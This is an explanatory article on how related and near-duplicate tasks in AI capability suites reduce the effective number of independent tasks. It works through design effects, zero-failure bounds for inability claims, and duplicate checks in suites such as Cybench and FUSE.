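# Related and near-duplicate tasks in AI capability suites, and how many independent tasks a suite contains

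## Why does it matter whether the tasks in a suite are independent?

A capability suite is a fixed collection of tasks that evaluators use to measure what an AI model can do in some domain, such as finding security flaws or writing working programs. The result is usually the share of tasks that the model solved, and readers judge how far to trust that figure partly by the number of tasks behind it. That number can mislead because suites often contain several tasks made from one pattern, with only names, numbers or a few lines of code changed. A model that fails one of these tasks will probably fail the others for the same reason, so sixty such results carry less information than sixty results on unrelated tasks. Survey researchers faced the question of how much less in the middle of the twentieth century, because people from one household tend to give similar answers.

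A *template* is a pattern from which authors make several tasks, and the tasks made from it form a *task family*. Tasks can also form a family without a template if they share a codebase, a subtask or a method of solution. Two tasks are *near-duplicates* if they are so similar that whoever solves one will probably solve the other. To study how tasks are related, evaluators run many models on the same suite and record the results in an *outcome matrix*, a table with one row per task, one column per model, and a pass or fail in each cell.

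Suppose a suite consists of sixty capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to recover a secret string. The sixty challenges come from six templates, with ten variants of each. One template might hide the string behind a database query that the solver can tamper with, and its variants would differ in the table names, the web page around the query and the string itself. A model fails all sixty challenges. What has the evaluator learned?

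### Arguments from failure

Whether tasks are independent matters most when a developer wants to release a model. An *inability claim* is an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed tasks that would reveal that capability. Such claims are part of safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case in which the developer argues that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

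Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a detailed version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They break down the objective that the model should pose no unacceptable cyber risk into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, including suites of CTFs, and measures the model on them. For example, the developer argues that the model is poor at discovering vulnerabilities by showing that it fails a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks. This assumes that the suite and the test conditions represent the real world. Goemans and colleagues want developers to support their choice of tasks with expert opinion or baseline experiments.

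Neither kind of support shows how many separate tests the suite contains. An expert may rightly judge each of the sixty challenges realistic even though all ten variants of a template depend on the same trick. On an ordinary leaderboard, overlooking this makes the error bars too narrow. When the suite is used to claim that a model lacks a capability, overlooking it also biases the result toward safety, because every redundant failure makes the model look safer than the evidence warrants.

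### Independent tasks and independent attempts

Two tasks are independent, for a given model, if its result on one does not change its chance of success on the other. This definition requires a source of randomness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, provides one by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions that its authors could have written. The evaluator wants to know the model's average success rate over that population. If the authors drew sixty tasks one at a time, the sixty results are independent. If they drew six templates and wrote ten variants of each, failure on one variant suggests that the template is hard for the model, so its chance of success on the other nine is lower.

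Evaluators often run the same task several times because language models generate answers partly at random. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark average into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness in the answers. Extra attempts reduce only the second part. In an example where success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, making two attempts per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, making four cuts it by half, and no number of attempts cuts it by more than two thirds.

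*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measures the correlation between repeated attempts at the same problem. In one set of logs, a small language model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on a fixed problem barely changed between sessions, and this drift produced a correlation of about 0.0007, so attempts at a fixed problem were very nearly independent of each other. But those attempts shared the problem's difficulty. Across four combinations of model and benchmark in another set of logs, differences in difficulty produced a correlation of 0.41 to 0.61 between two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem. For estimating the benchmark average, ten thousand answers to one problem gave about as much information as two independent answers.

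If the model in the CTF example attempts each of the sixty challenges ten times and never succeeds, the evaluator has 600 failures. These are good evidence that the model cannot solve those sixty challenges under these conditions, but they provide much less evidence about other challenges. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) found a published report that similarly mixed prompts and responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 counts four flagged prompts out of 328, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card supports an estimate of the rate per prompt, but not of the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

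### The design effect

The *intra-family correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly outcomes on two tasks from the same family are correlated. It is 0 if the variants are as unrelated as tasks from different templates, and 1 if the model always passes or fails a whole family at once. If each template has its own success rate for a given model (for example, 90% on one template's variants and 0% on another's), ρ is the variance of these rates across templates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the model's overall success rate.

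Its effect on an average follows from the variance of a sum. Take n tasks in F families of m tasks each, score every task 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let p be the chance of a pass. Each score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these n variances plus the covariances between all pairs of different tasks, counting each pair in both orders. Pairs from different families contribute nothing. Each task has m − 1 relatives, which makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs within families, each with covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding up and dividing by n² gives

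variance of the average = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With independent tasks only the first bracket would remain. The second is the *design effect*, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance; the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965. The *effective number of tasks* is the number of independent tasks that would give the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

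| ρ | Design effect (m = 10) | Effective number out of 60 | Limit with unlimited variants of six templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 31.6 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 16.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 12 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 6 | 6 |

Even a weak correlation between related tasks can greatly reduce the effective number of independent tasks in a suite. Kaur points out that the prompts in safety benchmarks often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, and that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective number of prompts would be about 29% of the nominal count.

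The last column of the table comes from substituting Fm for n, which makes the effective number Fm / (1 − ρ + mρ). As m grows, mρ dominates the denominator and the effective number approaches F/ρ. With six templates and ρ = 0.3, ten variants per template give 16.2 effective tasks, twenty give 17.9, a hundred give 19.5, and no number of variants gives more than 20. Bay and Yearick derive the same limit for repeated answers to one problem, where F is 1. They show that a cluster reaches half the limit at a size of (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is between two and three variants when ρ = 0.3.

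Real families differ in size, which lowers the effective number of tasks further. In the derivation, m then becomes the family size averaged over tasks (the sum of the squared sizes divided by n), which is larger than the plain average over families. If one template in the example supplied 35 of the sixty tasks and the other five supplied five each, m would be 22.5 instead of 10, and at ρ = 0.3 the effective number would drop from 16 to 8. For classroom trials, where the clusters are groups of students, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* accepts the plain average only when sizes vary little and gives the largest cluster size as the cautious choice.

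According to the same guide, most intra-cluster correlations in practice lie between 0.00 and 0.20, but variants of a test question can resemble each other more than students in a seminar do. Miller computed error bars for Anthropic models in two ways, first treating all questions as independent and then correcting for clusters. The correction multiplies the deviations from the mean score for every pair of questions in a cluster and sums the products, so it needs no assumed value of ρ. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as precise a score as roughly 700 independent ones would. Solving for ρ gives about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard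 error tripled.

### When every result is a failure

These error bars are useless for a model that fails every task. All sixty scores are zero, so none deviates from the mean, and both of Miller's formulas give a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator knew the model's success rate exactly.

Medicine has a better tool for this case, called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the rule for surgeons who report series of operations without a death or complication. If an event has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials produce no event with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 0.05. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1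 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

If a model fails sixty independent tasks, the exact formula puts the 95% upper bound on its average success rate at 4.9%. If the tasks are instead ten variants of each of six templates, and the model always passes or fails all ten variants of a template together, there are only six independent trials and the bound is 39%. (Six is too few for the shortcut, which would give 50%.) A model that could solve 40% of all the templates the suite might have included would fail all six randomly chosen templates about once in twenty suites, since 0.6⁶ is 0.047. Its chance of failing all sixty tasks if they were independent would be less than one in a trillion.

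Both figures concern the population of tasks from which the suite was drawn. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking test tasks to real use, a clean record places no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment. The sixty failures also don't indicate which figure is closer to the truth, because identical results could come from related tasks or from a weak model. Evidence about ρ has to come from models that solve some of the tasks, which is one reason to collect an outcome matrix.

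### Effective for what?

A suite has no single effective number. As a chapter from the UN Statistics Division explains for household surveys, the design effect depends on the quantity under estimation as well as on the design of the sample. The formula n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) is about the average score of one model, and other uses of the same sixty results need other counts. (Counts that start from the eigenvalues of an outcome matrix measure something else again, the number of separate directions in which models' results vary.)

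Ranking two models depends on the difference between their scores. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question, because this cancels the difficulty that a question poses to both models. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference under Miller's formula. The relevant correlation within a family is then the one between these differences, which may be smaller or larger than ρ for either model alone. If one model solves all ten variants of a single template, its rival solves none, and both fail the other fifty tasks, the first model's ten-task lead comes entirely from one template.

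An inability claim depends on the chance that a capable model would fail every task, and the variance of an average does not determine that chance. Bay and Yearick prove that the effective number is exact only for the success fraction; the probability of at least one success depends on how success rates are distributed across problems. In the CTF suite, for example, a model with an average success rate of 10% and ρ = 0.3 has an effective number of 16.2. It might solve 37% of variants on 27% of templates and none on the rest, and it would then fail all sixty challenges about 15% of the time. If it instead solved every variant on 3% of templates and 7% of variants on the rest, it would fail all sixty about 1% of the time. The average, the correlation and the effective number are the same in both cases. This is why Kaur regards putting an effective number into the zero-success formula as a rough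 heuristic, and prefers to model the dependence between outcomes directly.

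## How do tasks come to be related, and can this be seen from the tasks alone?

An evaluator must decide which tasks belong to the same family before estimating ρ. Some suites list their families. For the rest, the evaluator has to infer them from the task texts, code and solutions. Relations between tasks are often less tidy than ten variants of one template. Some hold in only one direction, and others depend on how the solver approaches the task.

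### Templates and revised challenges

Researchers often test language models on InterCode-CTF and Cybench, two public suites of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) selects sixteen Python challenges from these suites and summarises how to solve each one. Five of them, InterCode challenges 30 to 34, share a one-line summary: the solver derives a password from a check written into the program, or removes the check. A solver who thinks of this for one of the five can use it on the other four. Yet the paper's introduction describes the challenges in both suites as "all independent tasks". This probably means only that nobody built them as variants of one another, whereas the paper goes on to build such variants, making a family of 24 from each challenge. It would be hard to defend the claim that these five are statistically independent.

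The same summary shows how much the number of families depends on the level of description. The sixteen challenges have twelve different solution descriptions, but Honarvar and colleagues also sort them into three broad categories. Three challenges require the solver to write decryption code, ten to modify a supplied program, and three only to run one. They use these categories only to arrange the graphs, but an evaluator could reasonably count either twelve families or three, and would expect a higher ρ among the five password checks than among all ten modification tasks.

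Authors also produce related tasks by revising their earlier challenges. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects forty tasks from four professional-level competitions, including Noisy CRC and Noisier CRC. *SekaiCTF 2023 WriteUps* (2023), a competitor's notes, reproduces the programs behind both. In each, a server holds a random 512-bit key. The solver sends a polynomial, and the server uses it to compute a checksum of the key (CRC stands for cyclic redundancy check, a common error-detecting code). The server then returns the checksum hidden among random numbers, with three numbers per query in Noisy CRC and thirteen in Noisier CRC. Noisier CRC also rejects polynomials that factor into smaller ones and stops after 133 queries, but the rest of the code is almost the same.

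A method for the harder challenge, Noisier CRC, always works on the easier one, Noisy CRC. The solver can add ten random numbers to the three from Noisy CRC and shuffle them, which gives exactly the form of Noisier CRC's output. Not every method for the easier challenge works on the harder one. The intended solution to Noisy CRC relies on polynomials that factor, which Noisier CRC's server rejects. The competitor had solved Noisy CRC without such polynomials and could reuse most of that method. But it would have needed at least 171 queries on Noisier CRC, so the competitor had to find one more idea to solve it in 133.

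If a model cannot solve Noisy CRC, its failure on Noisier CRC adds almost no information, because a method that solved Noisier CRC would also have solved Noisy CRC. But if a model fails Noisier CRC, its result on Noisy CRC is still informative. The correlation ρ doesn't show this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

### Shared codebases

Many programming and security tasks concern the same piece of software, though they share no template. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to resolve 500 issues reported in open-source Python projects. The issues come from twelve repositories, with 231 from the web framework Django alone. CyberGym, in which agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities, has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects, an average of about eight per project.

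Two Django issues may share little beyond the project's layout, its conventions and the way its tests run, so their ρ is probably far lower than that of the five password checks. But the design effect multiplies ρ by the size of the family, and Django alone brings the average family size, taken over the 500 tasks, above 100. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the 500 tasks would estimate an average score no more precisely than 80 independent tasks would. The same ρ among five password checks would increase the variance of their average by a fifth.

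How much a shared codebase matters also depends on what the results are used to claim. If a company wants to know how well a model repairs Django, then Django issues are a sample from the right population, and it doesn't matter that they share a repository. If the company wants to know how well the model repairs Python software in general, it has sampled only twelve projects, and nearly half of its evidence comes from Django.

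### Shared steps

In other families, the tasks share part of the work. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with between one and twenty somewhat similar tasks. Most of the tasks belong to a collection called HCAST. One is named symbolic_regression/level_2, which suggests a series of graded levels. If higher levels build on lower ones, a model that fails the first level will almost certainly fail the others. METR treats tasks in the same family as dependent throughout its analysis. It gives each task in a large family less weight. When it checks how well a statistical model predicts new results, it leaves out whole families at a time, because results on similar tasks would leak information about the one left out.

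Steps within a single task can form a chain too. Zhang and colleagues break each Cybench task into questions that an agent answers in order. For MOTP, a challenge about bypassing a one-time password, the agent has to name the file that leaks the login details, the file that contains the flaw, the faulty operator, the type of value that exploits it, and finally the secret string. In the run printed in the paper, GPT-4o answered the second question wrongly and the other four correctly. It could recover because the third question named the file it had failed to identify.

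A cyber range usually gives no such hints. It is a simulated network in which an attacker has to take over some machines before reaching others. Suppose a range has thirty steps in a fixed order and an agent gets stuck on the fifth. A report could list 26 steps that the agent did not complete, but the agent attempted only one of them. The result does not measure its skill at the other 25, which it might well have completed if it had started there. Evaluators can test this by starting the agent partway along the chain, much as Cybench does with its questions.

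Tasks on different topics can also share an obstacle. Many Cybench tasks run on a remote server, and the agent has to connect to it before it can show any skill in cryptography or web security. In one log from the task Robust CBC, the agent listed thirteen commands, most of them attempts to find the server on the network, and never reached it. Another agent, which had an interactive terminal, stopped a slow network scan, searched a narrower range of addresses and found the server. Failures to find the server would be correlated across all tasks that use a remote server, whatever their topic.

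Tasks are occasionally related by accident. According to *SekaiCTF 2023 WriteUps*, several web challenges in that contest shared one internet address, and a competitor solved Leakless Note through a flaw in another of them, Chunky. The organisers had not intended this link, and comparing the two challenges' texts would not have revealed it.

### Comparing the wording of tasks

Comparing texts takes less compute than any other way of searching for related tasks. A program cuts each text into overlapping sequences of, say, eight characters. For each pair of texts, it divides the number of distinct sequences that occur in both by the number that occur in at least one. The result is the *Jaccard similarity*, which is 0 if the texts share no sequences and 1 if they share all of them. The method works well for tasks made from one template with only a name or a number changed, but it fails when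 the same idea is expressed in different words.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives an example of two mathematics problems from different benchmarks, one about spools of thread and the other about pairs of socks. Each asks what percentage of the items have a certain colour, and anyone who can solve one can very probably solve the other. Yet when both texts are put in lower case and their spaces removed, their Jaccard similarity is only about 0.06, and every shared sequence comes from the phrase "What percent of her". A threshold low enough to catch this pair would also join unrelated problems that end in the same question. Calling these two "the same problem" also involves some judgement, because the thread problem lists light and dark blue separately and so requires an extra addition.

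Wording can also make unrelated tasks look alike. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) built RedundantQA, a test set of multiple-choice questions on biology, history, economics and popular culture, to separate similarity in wording from similarity in the knowledge required. Each reference question comes with two paraphrases, which require the same knowledge, and two lookalikes, which reuse much of its wording but have different answers.

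An invented example in this form shows that comparing character sequences can badly misjudge which questions are near-duplicates. The reference question is "Which organelle produces most of a cell's energy?" A paraphrase is "Where in the cell is the bulk of ATP made?", and a lookalike is "Which organelle produces most of a cell's proteins?" The lookalike has a Jaccard similarity of 0.64 with the reference question, although its answer is the ribosome and the reference answer is the mitochondrion. The paraphrase has a similarity of 0. An evaluator who removed near-duplicates by this measure would delete the lookalike, which tests a different fact, and keep the paraphrase, which tests the same fact as the reference question.

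*Embeddings* are meant to reduce this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, measure the similarity of two questions by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products. To shrink a benchmark, they go through its questions in order and drop any question whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds a threshold.

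Wang and colleagues also drop a question if models' results on it correlate strongly enough with their results on an earlier question. They argue that comparing text and comparing results each find overlaps that the other would miss. If they are right, embeddings of the text don't reliably predict which questions models pass and fail together.

Agentic tasks are also hard to compare because the prompt may contain hardly any of the task. Cybench gives its agents a standard description that asks them to capture the flag on a certain server and lists the files in the starting directory. Two prompts can therefore look nearly identical even when their challenges have nothing in common. Comparing the tasks requires looking at the files, the server and the solution.

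### Solutions, code and the inside of a model

Comparing text is no more reliable for code than for prose. Software by Honarvar and colleagues can rename every variable in a challenge, insert loops that never run, add comments in several languages, and finally pass the program through a tool that encrypts its text strings and compresses the result. After the last step, two versions of one program may share hardly any character sequences, although none of these changes affects the weakness or the way to exploit it.

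The solution does survive the changes. The software confirms that a changed challenge is still solvable by checking it against the original's reference solution. An evaluator can test whether any two tasks are related in a similar way, by running the solution to one on the other and, if it fails, seeing how much of it has to change. Cybench is well suited to this because Zhang and colleagues attached a working solution script to each of its forty tasks. Other suites are less convenient. For example, Honarvar and colleagues had to leave out some InterCode challenges whose solutions contained an error or did not exist as a program.

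A reference solution records only one way to solve a task. Someone who compared the intended solutions of the two CRC challenges would find that the first solution fails on the second challenge's server, and might classify the challenges as unrelated, even though the competitor's own solutions shared most of their code. For a model, the relevant comparison is between the methods it would use, which may differ from the reference solutions.

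This is one reason to look at what happens in a model as it handles a task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give a model a question together with the correct answer and record the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word of that answer. They average these over the answer and measure how far the averages for two questions diverge. Questions with similar predictions get a similarity close to 1. A clustering algorithm then divides the benchmark into between two and twenty groups. These groups are broad topics, too coarse to pick out near-duplicates, and another model's predictions can produce different groups. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the method on versions of RedundantQA and on school subjects from another benchmark. Their estimates of how evenly a model's performance spreads over the groups correlated strongly with the values computed from the true groups.

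*Qwen-Scope* uses a model's internal state to measure how redundant a benchmark is. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to describe another model's internal state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. These items, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as text in a particular language. The released autoencoders have dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at a time. The Qwen Team records which features are active at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each question. By this measure, a benchmark is redundant if it activates few features for its size and a few of its questions are enough to activate most of those features.

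The team compared this with a measure based on results, which tracks how quickly a random subset of questions reproduces the ranking of 26 models. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.85. That is high for a method that needs no answers from the models, but the 26 models were pretraining checkpoints that differed in training time and data mixture, and results from a more varied set might differ in other ways. Both measures also tend to rise with the number of questions. This could explain part of the agreement but not all of it, because GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, came out as more redundant than a general-knowledge benchmark of 3,000 questions.

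Features can also show that one benchmark contains much of another. In *Qwen-Scope*, the harder mathematics benchmark MATH activated 63% of the features that GSM8K activated, while GSM8K activated only 10% of the features that MATH activated. The two CRC challenges are related in a similar way, but here the relation is between whole benchmarks. The redundancy score also describes a whole benchmark, so an evaluator can't use either number to decide which tasks to put in one family.

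### The duplicate check in FUSE

Few evaluations of dangerous capabilities report a search for near-duplicates. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one for the questions in its framework, which tests models for chemical and biological risks. Part of the framework is a set of 200 open-ended questions from three existing benchmarks. A language model scores how usable the answers would be for causing harm.

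Jin and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity over eight-character sequences for all 19,900 pairs of 200 questions. The similarity was 0.50 or more in 155 pairs and reached 0.974 in the most similar pair, but no two questions were identical. With a threshold of 0.80, they classified 38 questions as redundant. All 38 come from ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols that supplied 66 of the 200. These 66 form 28 groups, ten of which contain more than one question. Those ten are one group each of 12, 9, 7 and 4 questions, four groups of 3, and two groups of 2. The 134 questions outside ProtocolQA have no near-duplicates. Jin and colleagues conclude that the 200 questions amount to 162 unique ones, and that a confidence interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

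That factor is too small if the questions in a group really do behave alike. The number of groups is not the effective number of tasks for a plain average, because a plain average gives a group of twelve questions twelve times the weight of a single question. Suppose that ρ is 1 within every group. Then the variance of the average depends on the squared group sizes:

12² + 9² + 7² + 4² + 4 × 3² + 2 × 2² + 152 × 1² = 486.

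The 152 single questions are the 134 from the other sources and the 18 ProtocolQA questions that have no near-duplicate. The effective number is 200²/486, or about 82, which is half of what the paper reports. The interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56.

For lower values of ρ, the formula for unequal families applies. The family size averaged over questions is 486/200 = 2.43, so the effective number is 200/(1 + 1.43ρ). At ρ = 0.5 it is 117. It equals 162 when ρ is about 0.16, so the paper's factor of 1.11 is right only if near-duplicates are fairly weakly related. They could be, if ProtocolQA questions share the long text of a protocol but ask about different parts of it. That would make them closer to RedundantQA's lookalikes than to its paraphrases, but the text comparison can't show which they resemble more.

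The figure of 162 becomes correct, still assuming that ρ is 1, if each group counts equally instead of each question. Jin and colleagues also report an average weighted this way. The ranking of the twelve models by expected harm hardly changes (rank correlation 0.99), but some of the numbers do. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 23.0% of the questions (46 of 200), which becomes 28.4% when groups count equally (46 of 162). This is possible only if none of the 46 questions had a near-duplicate, so the model gave a usable answer to every question that did have one.

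Jin and colleagues note that duplication does not shift an average in expectation. This holds if the duplicated questions are typical of the rest. Here they all came from one source, whose questions Claude Opus 4.5 answered more often than the rest, so duplication shifted the estimate and made it look more precise than it was.

Jin and colleagues compared the 3,773 multiple-choice questions that measure knowledge with the 298 scenarios that test whether models give in to persistent requests. No question came within 0.50 of any scenario, so those two parts of the framework don't repeat each other. But Jin and colleagues did not look for duplicates within either part, or check whether any of the material had appeared in the models' training data.

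The 0.80 threshold is also a choice. The ten groups contain 143 pairs of questions, so at least twelve of the 155 pairs with a similarity of 0.50 or more lie outside any group. A lower threshold would merge some groups and reduce the count further.

Looser relations could matter even more than near-duplicates. Jin and colleagues also sorted the 200 questions into eleven topics, two of which, chemical safety and general enabling knowledge in biology, contain 71 and 64 questions. Averaged over questions, the topic size is nearly 49, so a correlation (ρ) of only 0.03 within topics would inflate the variance as much as complete duplication within the ProtocolQA groups. Comparing character sequences would not detect a relation that weak, and embeddings could at best recover the topics, not the value of ρ.

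### Counting tasks by similarity

Grouping tasks requires a yes-or-no decision on each pair. Methods from other fields instead compute an effective number from degrees of similarity, and they are useful when no model has yet attempted a suite.

Biologists who study protein families have a similar problem, because their databases contain many nearly identical sequences from closely related organisms. A common solution is to give each sequence a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of sequences, including itself, that match it in at least, say, 80% of positions. The sum of the weights is the effective number of sequences. If twelve sequences match one another and no others, each gets a weight of 1/12 and the group counts as one. If the members of each FUSE group are all similar enough to one another to meet the threshold, and to nothing outside the group, the sum is 162.

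The weights also give a sensible count for chains of similar tasks. Suppose that task A resembles B and B resembles C, but the similarity between A and C is below the threshold. Joining every linked pair would count all three as one task. The weights for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to about 1.33 tasks.

The *Vendi score*, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed as a measure of the diversity of a dataset, does without a threshold. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of n tasks, with 1 on the diagonal. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1. (Each eigenvalue is the share of one independent direction in the table.) The score is the exponential of the entropy of these shares λ:

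Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

Two tasks with similarity s have shares of (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if s is 0, about 1.75 if s is 0.5, and 1 if s is 1. For n tasks with no similarity, every share is 1/n and the score is n.

If the similarity between two FUSE questions is 1 when they are in the same group and 0 otherwise, each group contributes one share, equal to its size divided by 200, and the Vendi score is 131. The same shares also give the other two results. There are 162 nonzero shares, and one divided by the sum of the squared shares is 82. This last quantity is the *participation ratio*, the squared sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The three results differ because the measures penalise large groups to different degrees. When near-duplicates behave identically, 82 corresponds to the precision of the plain average and 162 to that of the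 average over groups. The Vendi score of 131 describes how varied the questions are and does not belong in a confidence interval for either average.

Using real similarities instead of zeros and ones creates a larger problem. A similarity of 0.5 between two texts does not mean a correlation of 0.5 between results. If the prompts of sixty unrelated challenges all followed one format, as Cybench's do, and the format alone gave every pair a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi score would be about 15, even if the challenges were independent. Conversely, sixty paraphrases of one task with no wording in common would score 60 if similarity were measured by comparing character sequences. To know which similarities correspond to a high ρ and which to no correlation, an evaluator needs some tasks that models have already attempted.

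## Do models pass and fail variants of one task together?

The most direct test is to change a task without changing how to solve it, then run many models on every version. Honarvar and colleagues did this in February 2026 with their sixteen Python challenges, and several groups have run similar tests on mathematics problems since 2024.

### Twenty-four versions of sixteen challenges

Each family in the experiment consists of an original program and 23 altered versions. Four alterations insert redundant loops, conditional statements, functions and comments, respectively. A fifth inserts all four but fewer of each, so that the program ends up no longer than it would with one kind alone. The original and these five programs, each with and without renaming, make twelve versions. Obfuscating all twelve with the tool that encrypts and compresses code makes another twelve.

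Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. They also ran four of them with a high reasoning setting, which made thirteen configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, with three guesses at the secret string and up to 200,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 1,040 runs for each kind of alteration and almost 25,000 in all.

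| Version | Runs that succeeded | Highest possible correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | – |
| Renamed | 97.3% | 0.86 |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% | 0.81 |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% | 0.40 |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% | 0.19 |
| Renamed, then combined insertions | 55.7% | 0.16 |
| Obfuscated | 28.4% | 0.09 |

(The last column is calculated from the success rates, as explained below.)

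Renaming and comments made almost no difference. The models also worked in much the same way on renamed programs, making 4,535 tool calls across all runs compared with 4,440 on the originals, so a renamed challenge is effectively the same task. The combined insertions nearly doubled tool calls, to 8,776, because the models had to search through many irrelevant lines for the few that mattered.

Across the experiment, 97.9% of failed runs hit the token limit, 1.1% used up their three guesses, and 1% hit a limit on the number of messages. Two DeepSeek runs on one obfuscated challenge had different outcomes for a reason unrelated to the weakness the challenge was meant to test. In both, the model quickly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to decompress it. One script worked, and the model then solved the challenge with little trouble. The other contained a syntax error,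 and by the time the model had a working script, it had too few tokens left to finish.

An average over families also doesn't show that obfuscation affected some families more than others. In three of the sixteen challenges, the solver only has to run a supplied program, and models solved these under every alteration. Assuming they succeeded in all 195 runs on the obfuscated versions of these three, they succeeded in about 100 of the other 845 runs, or 12%.

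### Why a low correlation does not make two tasks independent

When two tasks differ greatly in difficulty, the correlation between their results has to be low, however closely the tasks are related. Correlation is therefore an unreliable measure of how closely an obfuscated challenge is related to its original.

Suppose that every run that solves the obfuscated version would also have solved the original. No relation between the two could be closer, given their success rates. Out of 1,000 pairs of runs, 284 then solve both versions, 696 solve only the original, 20 solve neither, and none solves only the obfuscated version. Write h for the success rate on the harder version and e for the rate on the easier one. The share of pairs that solve both is h, and under independence it would be he, so the covariance is h − he, or h(1 − e). Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(h(1 − h)) and √(e(1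 − e)), gives

highest possible correlation = √[h(1 − e) / (e(1 − h))].

For h = 0.284 and e = 0.98, this is √(0.00568 / 0.702), or about 0.09. Two unrelated tasks with the same success rates would produce nearly the same table, with both versions unsolved in about 14 pairs per 1,000 instead of 20. An evaluator would need very many runs to tell the two situations apart.

The correlation of 0.09 is the right number for the error bar of an average score, because a task that nearly every run solves adds little variance, whatever other tasks it is related to. But it is misleading for an inability claim. In the example, any run that fails the original is certain to fail the obfuscated version too, so the second failure adds no evidence. An evaluator who relied on this correlation to treat the two tasks as independent would count the same failure twice. Reporting all four counts avoids this mistake.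 Dividing the correlation by its highest possible value also helps, but the result is unstable when that value is as small as 0.09.

High agreement can make unrelated tasks look related. With success rates of 98.0% and 97.3%, the original and renamed versions would give the same result in about 95% of pairs even if their results were independent. The success rates alone therefore cannot establish that the versions should be treated as one task. The case for doing so rests on how Honarvar and colleagues made the versions and how the models worked on them.

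Two obfuscated versions of one challenge, by contrast, must be strongly correlated. If two such versions each have a success rate of 28.4%, and models always solve the three trivial challenges and solve the other thirteen 12% of the time, the correlation with all models pooled is about 0.58, even if results within the thirteen are unrelated. So one family can contain one pair of tasks with a correlation of at most 0.09 and another with a correlation above 0.5. The 0.58 depends heavily on the three trivial challenges. Honarvar and colleagues suggest dropping these from evaluations because nearly every model solves them, and without them the correlation could be much lower.

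### What the experiment leaves open about failure

Claims that a model can't do something are based on its failures, but this experiment was not designed to study how failures on hard challenges cluster. Honarvar and colleagues chose original challenges that models could already solve, and only about 21 of the 1,040 runs on them failed. That is far too few to show whether a model that can't find the exploit in one version also can't find it in the others.

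The models failed many altered versions in the experiment, mostly because of the extra work these required. They had usually found and exploited the weakness in the original. A developer who put obfuscated challenges in a suite and reported the failures as inability to exploit such weaknesses would be wrong about most of these models. Many of the failures might disappear together with a larger token budget, since all twelve obfuscated versions in a family require the solver to get past the same compression.

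To test whether models fail variants together, an evaluator would have to start with challenges that most models fail and check whether a model that fails the original ever solves a variant. The families would also have to be more distinct than these sixteen, five of which come from the InterCode password checks that share one solution.

### Templated mathematics problems

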